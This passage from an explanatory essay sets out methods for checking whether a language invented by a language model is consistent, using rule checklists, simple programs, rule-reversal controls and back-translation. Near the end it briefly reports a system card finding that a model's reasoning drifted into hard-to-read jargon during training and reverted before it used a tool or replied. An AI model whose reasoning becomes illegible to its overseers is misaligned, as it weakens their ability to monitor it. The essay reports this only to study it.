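These examples show that people make the same kinds of error, but not that they make them as often as models do. Taguchi and Sproat say that rearranging a sentence into a new word order is straightforward for trained linguists, but did not measure how many mistakes linguists make. Alper and colleagues compared the variety of their languages with that of real languages, but did not test any human-made language for consistency.

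A fair comparison of people and models would need unedited first drafts, because human inventors can correct a language for years before anyone else sees it. People and models would work from the same list of features, write grammar sketches of the same size and translate the same sentences. Judges would not know who had written which language. They would record whether the text obeyed each rule every time it applied, because scoring whole sentences would favour whoever wrote the simpler grammar. The comparison would also need separate results for experienced inventors and beginners.

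The direction of the errors also matters, because if familiar languages influence people the way they influence models, Turkish speakers should err toward Turkish word order and English speakers toward English. The researchers would also point out contradictions to both groups and record whether they repaired or excused them. With about twenty languages in each group and standard errors like those in Alper and colleagues' study, a difference in consistency of less than about 14 points could easily be due to chance.

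If people broke rules as often as models do and in similar ways, explanations specific to language models would be much less convincing. People might instead make as many errors in a first draft but correct most of them on rereading. The important difference would then be in revision. ConlangCrafter's critic and editor raised consistency only from 0.43 to 0.54.

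## How to tell a consistent invented language from a confabulated one

The basic test is to fix the rules in writing, have a model translate sentences that are not in the sketch, and compare the translations with the rules. A careless test can make a language look much better or worse than it is. Most of the steps below come from ConlangCrafter and the experiments of Zimmerman and colleagues, and the rest check for faults that those methods can miss.

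### Freeze the rules and split them up

The check starts with a saved copy of the language sketch that stays unedited. Later edits can change the rules to match the mistakes, as happened with the adjective rule in Glorp. New words and rules go on a separate, dated list. If an example in the sketch already breaks a rule, the tester records the conflict and removes the example before saving the copy, because the model may otherwise imitate it.

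Then rewrite the sketch as claims that a sentence can either obey or break. For the toy language, with *k* among its consonants, the list is short:

| Claim | Applies to |
|---|---|
| Every syllable is one consonant plus one vowel | Every word |
| The verb comes first | Every sentence |
| An adjective follows its noun | Sentences with an adjective |
| A plural noun ends in *-ka* | Plural nouns |

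The second column keeps sentences that don't test a rule from inflating its score. For example, "Birds sing" has no adjective, so a correct translation of it is no evidence for the adjective rule.

Some rules, such as Voxphera's three genders without endings, produce no checkable claim. The share of such rules in a sketch is worth recording, because a perfect score means little for a grammar with very few checkable claims.

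### Let a program check the mechanical rules

A short program can check sounds, vowel harmony and simple word order without a judge model. For the toy language's syllables, the one-line pattern `^([ptkdmnlrsv][aeiou])+$` accepts only words made of consonant-vowel pairs. For tongue-root harmony in ConlangCrafter's published language, the program flags any word, such as *muna* "moon", that mixes vowels from the set *i*, *e*, *u*, *o* with vowels from the set *ɪ*, *ɛ*, *ʊ*, *ɔ*, *a*.

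For word order, the program looks up each word in the dictionary and replaces it with V for a verb, N for a noun or A for an adjective. *Mavo toluka pado* becomes V N A, and *Lume nemika sero* becomes A N V. The program then checks that the first letter is V and that every A comes right after an N. It should use the dictionary and not the model's gloss, because the gloss can be wrong too, as it was for Glorp's *plopa*.

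This check can miss a grammatical sentence with the wrong meaning. If a model translates "Dogs see big birds" as *Vasi toluka pado nemika*, the program accepts the V N A N order, even though the sentence describes big dogs instead of big birds. A person still has to compare the meaning with the English. Where the rules allow only one translation, the program can require an exact match instead.

The program can also check the rules against each other before anyone translates anything, by producing every form the grammar requires, such as the plural of every noun and the negative of every verb. In the published language, the negative of *ⁿdemi* "know" would fail this check at once.

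The program itself needs testing, and *From Parallels to Divergence* (2026), a study of how language models learn grammar, shows a convenient way to make the test sentences. It uses 96 artificial grammars to generate correct sentences, then swaps the relevant words to make an incorrect version of each. A good checker should accept every correct sentence and reject every incorrect one. The first Glorp translation program would have failed this test because it ignored case endings. Inconsistent typing can also cause errors. If some ejectives are written with a curly apostrophe and others with a straight one, a program that looks for only one kind will miss the others.

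### Collect new translations in fresh sessions

Each translation should come from a new session that contains only the frozen sketch and one English sentence. In a continuing chat, the model can copy the word order of its first answer, so twenty translations may amount to only one independent result. Zimmerman and colleagues collected 50 separate outputs for each rule and model. For most rules, they also chose at random among three wordings of the prompt, because small changes in wording can change a model's behavior.

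The test sentences should include many that a model would get wrong by ignoring the grammar. Xu and Guan (2026) discarded their first design for *SILICA*, a benchmark of tiny invented languages, because a simple strategy that ignored the evidence made the right decision 93% of the time. A word-order test has the same weakness if the invented language uses English word order, since a model can pass just by writing in English order.

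Twenty sentences without a mistake are weaker evidence than they seem. If a model breaks a rule with probability *e* each time, independently, the chance of *n* correct sentences in a row is (1 − *e*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest error rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result:

| Sentences, all correct | Error rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
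| 50 | 6% |

Only sentences to which the rule applies count towards *n*.

### Score each rule and each sentence

The two scores answer different questions. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model translates 20 sentences into the toy language:

| | Cases | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Verb first | 20 | 19 |
| Adjective after noun | 12 | 10 |
| Plural in *-ka* | 15 | 14 |
| Whole sentence | 20 | 17 |

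The four errors fall in only three sentences because one sentence, like *Lume nemika sero*, breaks two rules. The last row shows how usable the translations are, while the rows above it show where the errors are, mostly with adjectives. Alper and colleagues published only the whole-sentence score, so their results can't show whether a few hard rules caused most of the failures.

### Sort the failures

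Each problem then has to be classified as a contradiction, an exception or an underspecification. An idea from SILICA separates contradiction from underspecification fairly exactly. A sentence is a contradiction if no complete grammar that agrees with the frozen rules allows it with the intended meaning. If some of these grammars allow it and others don't, it is a case of underspecification.

By this test, *Vasi toluka nemika* for "Dogs see birds" is open, because only some of the grammars start the sentence with the one who sees. *Lume nemika sero* is a contradiction, because none of the grammars allows it.

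In one of Xu and Guan's examples, 16 possible languages fit the clues. The word *helu* means "fox" in all of them, so the clues determine its meaning, but they don't determine the word order, because eight of the languages put the subject first and eight put the verb first. This method works perfectly for formal rules, but for rules written in prose, someone first has to decide what each rule covers. That was the whole difficulty with *sɔpɔ me* "my book". In such cases, the best a tester can do is write down both readings and report the score under each.

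An irregular form counts as a legitimate exception only if it was in the frozen sketch. Explanations added later go on the separate list, and the next version of the language can adopt any of them.

It would be risky to leave this sorting to a judge model. Even on the simpler question of whether a translation was consistent, o3 agreed only partly with the linguists who checked ConlangCrafter. Xu and Guan directly tested whether models could tell if the evidence settled an answer, using 192 groups of eight questions. Eight models with up to 32 billion parameters answered without written reasoning, and none got all the questions in any group right. A 235-billion-parameter model that could write out its reasoning did so for 11 groups. None of these models was among the strongest of late 2026, which may do much better, but a tester should check that before relying on one.

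### Reverse a rule

A high score does not show that the model used the rule, because it might have written the same sentences without it. The rule-swap control tests whether the rule matters by reversing it, keeping everything else the same, and collecting the translations again in new sessions.

The figures in this table are invented. Each row shows a possible result for a model that translated 20 phrases with adjectives under each version of the sketch.

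| | Noun first when the rule requires it | Noun first after the rule is reversed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rule controls the order | 18 of 20 | 2 of 20 | 80 points |
| The rule has little effect | 18 of 20 | 15 of 20 | 15 points |

Both models get 90% of phrases correct under the original rule. When the rule is reversed, the model in the second row follows it in just 5 of 20 phrases. That is only three more phrases in the reversed order than it produced under the original rule, a difference that could easily be chance (*p* ≈ 0.41). Its average over the two versions is 57.5%, barely above the 50% it would get if the rule had no effect on its word order.

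The control doesn't show what produced the order instead. English can't explain it here, because English puts adjectives first. The model may have copied old example phrases still in the sketch, so the examples have to be reversed along with the rule or left out. Reversing a rule that other rules depend on could also create a new contradiction, so it is best to choose one that they don't depend on.

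Some rules can be tested by changing a single consonant in the dictionary. Ejective Displacement makes word order depend on spelling, so such a change should move a word. If the word for "dog" is *jɔkʼɔ*, "big dog" is *jɔkʼɔ ᵐbulo*. If the dictionary has *jɔkɔ* instead, "big dog" should become *ᵐbulo jɔkɔ*. A model that keeps the old order is not applying the rule, even if it can explain the rule well.

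As a related control, Zimmerman and colleagues also collected ordinary stories from prompts that didn't mention their rare letter pairs. For Qwen3 with reasoning, the pairs typically made up 0% of the text in those stories, 2% when the prompt only listed the pairs, and 63% when it presented them as the parts of a new language. Llama-3's results for the last two prompts were too similar to tell apart reliably, so its slight increase over ordinary stories is not good evidence that it followed the instruction.

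### Count the exceptions

A model can make any text agree with its grammar by adding enough exceptions. The description-length test asks whether the grammar is still a summary. It adds up the length of the grammar and the length of whatever one must still specify to reproduce the text:

total length = length of the grammar + length of the text, given the grammar

If the total is no shorter than a plain list of the sentences, the grammar has summarized nothing.

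For 20 phrases that each have one noun and one adjective, recording the word order without a rule takes one bit per phrase, or 20 bits. With a rule, only the number of exceptions and which phrases they are need to be recorded. The number can be anything from 0 to 20, so recording it takes log₂ 21 ≈ 4.4 bits. If there are *k* exceptions, identifying them takes log₂ of the number of ways to choose *k* phrases from 20, in bits.

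| Exceptions | Bits needed with the rule | Bits needed without it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.4 | 20 |
| 2 | 12.0 | 20 |
| 5 | 18.3 | 20 |
| 10 | 21.9 | 20 |

Stating the rule itself would add a little to the second column. A rule with two exceptions is clearly worth having, but one with ten is worse than having no rule.

In ConlangCrafter's published language, fourteen dictionary words contain a prenasalized stop. The next vowel is +ATR in twelve of them, as the rule requires, and the other two are the declared exceptions *kʼaⁿda* "sleep" and *ᵑɡaja* "river". By the same method, encoding the vowel types takes 10.4 bits with the rule and 14 without it. The rule shortens the description despite its exceptions, though not by much because there are so few words. The rule that the model invented to explain "The big dog is sleeping" makes the description longer, because it covers only one sentence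 and conflicts with phrases already in the grammar.

A very short grammar doesn't automatically win, because the text then takes longer to specify. Wording an excuse as a general rule, such as "Verbs of sound come last", doesn't shorten the combined description of grammar and text if the rule covers only *Lume nemika sero*. A tester could check whether the rule applies more widely by adding verbs for barking and whistling and collecting new sentences. If those verbs also come last, the model has been following a rule that the original sketch left out. *Lume nemika sero* still contradicts the frozen version of the grammar, but the next version could reasonably include the rule.

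### Translate back into English

Another test gives the sketch and the invented sentence to a second model and asks for an English translation. If the translation matches the original, the sentence has kept its meaning, but it may still be ungrammatical. For example, a reader with the toy dictionary would easily translate *Lume nemika sero* as "Red birds sing".

A correct translation is even weaker evidence if the reader can see the gloss, since "red bird-PL sing" nearly gives the answer. Familiar words also let a reader guess the meaning. Anyone who knows some Spanish can guess much of *y-n cas-a grand-a tiene-y*, the sentence from The Language Closet, without using the grammar. Two models can also share a wrong assumption. If the translator writes "Dogs see birds" as *Toluka vasi nemika*, in English order, a second model that also assumes English order will translate it correctly even though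 the sentence breaks the verb-first rule.

A stricter version of the test hides the gloss and uses unfamiliar words in sentences whose meaning depends on the grammar. "Dogs see birds" and "Birds see dogs" work well because both are plausible. The tester should also give another session the dictionary without the grammar. If that session does equally well, the grammar wasn't needed. On 20 sentences with two possible readings each, guessing would average about 10 correct and reach 15 or more about 2% of the time.

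The same caution applies to Weft, a notation that ChatGPT invented and other models then read. Models learn from much of the same text, so they may interpret an abbreviation or symbol the same way without using Weft's stated rules. A better test would be to swap the meanings of two symbols in the key, because a model that uses the key should then swap them too.

A notation with no stated rules can't be checked against them, so it needs a different test. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 reports that in some long training runs, especially in a card puzzle, the model's reasoning filled with invented jargon, strange punctuation and emojis, usually returning to normal just before it used a tool or replied to a person. Anthropic had a judge model score how hard the reasoning was to follow, but testing whether the jargon is systematic would require checking that each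 symbol is used the same way across passages.

### Checks for casual users and researchers

Someone who wants a language for a story doesn't need most of this. They can save the rules, paste them into a new chat and ask for ten sentences, most of which use features the grammar treats differently from English, such as adjectives or plurals. A text search will find letters outside the sound inventory, and two or three word-order rules are easy to check by eye. Reversing one rule in another new chat takes a few more minutes. It is better to look for errors directly than to ask the model whether the language is consistent. If a sentence is wrong, it is better to correct it before accepting a new exception.

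Comparing models requires the whole procedure, including a tested program, scores for each rule, and enough sessions to distinguish a real difference from chance. At least two linguists should classify the unclear cases without seeing a judge model's verdict. Alper and colleagues found that too laborious for all 200 of their translations, but if a program checks the mechanical rules first, the linguists can focus on the sentences that need interpretation and a random sample of those that passed.
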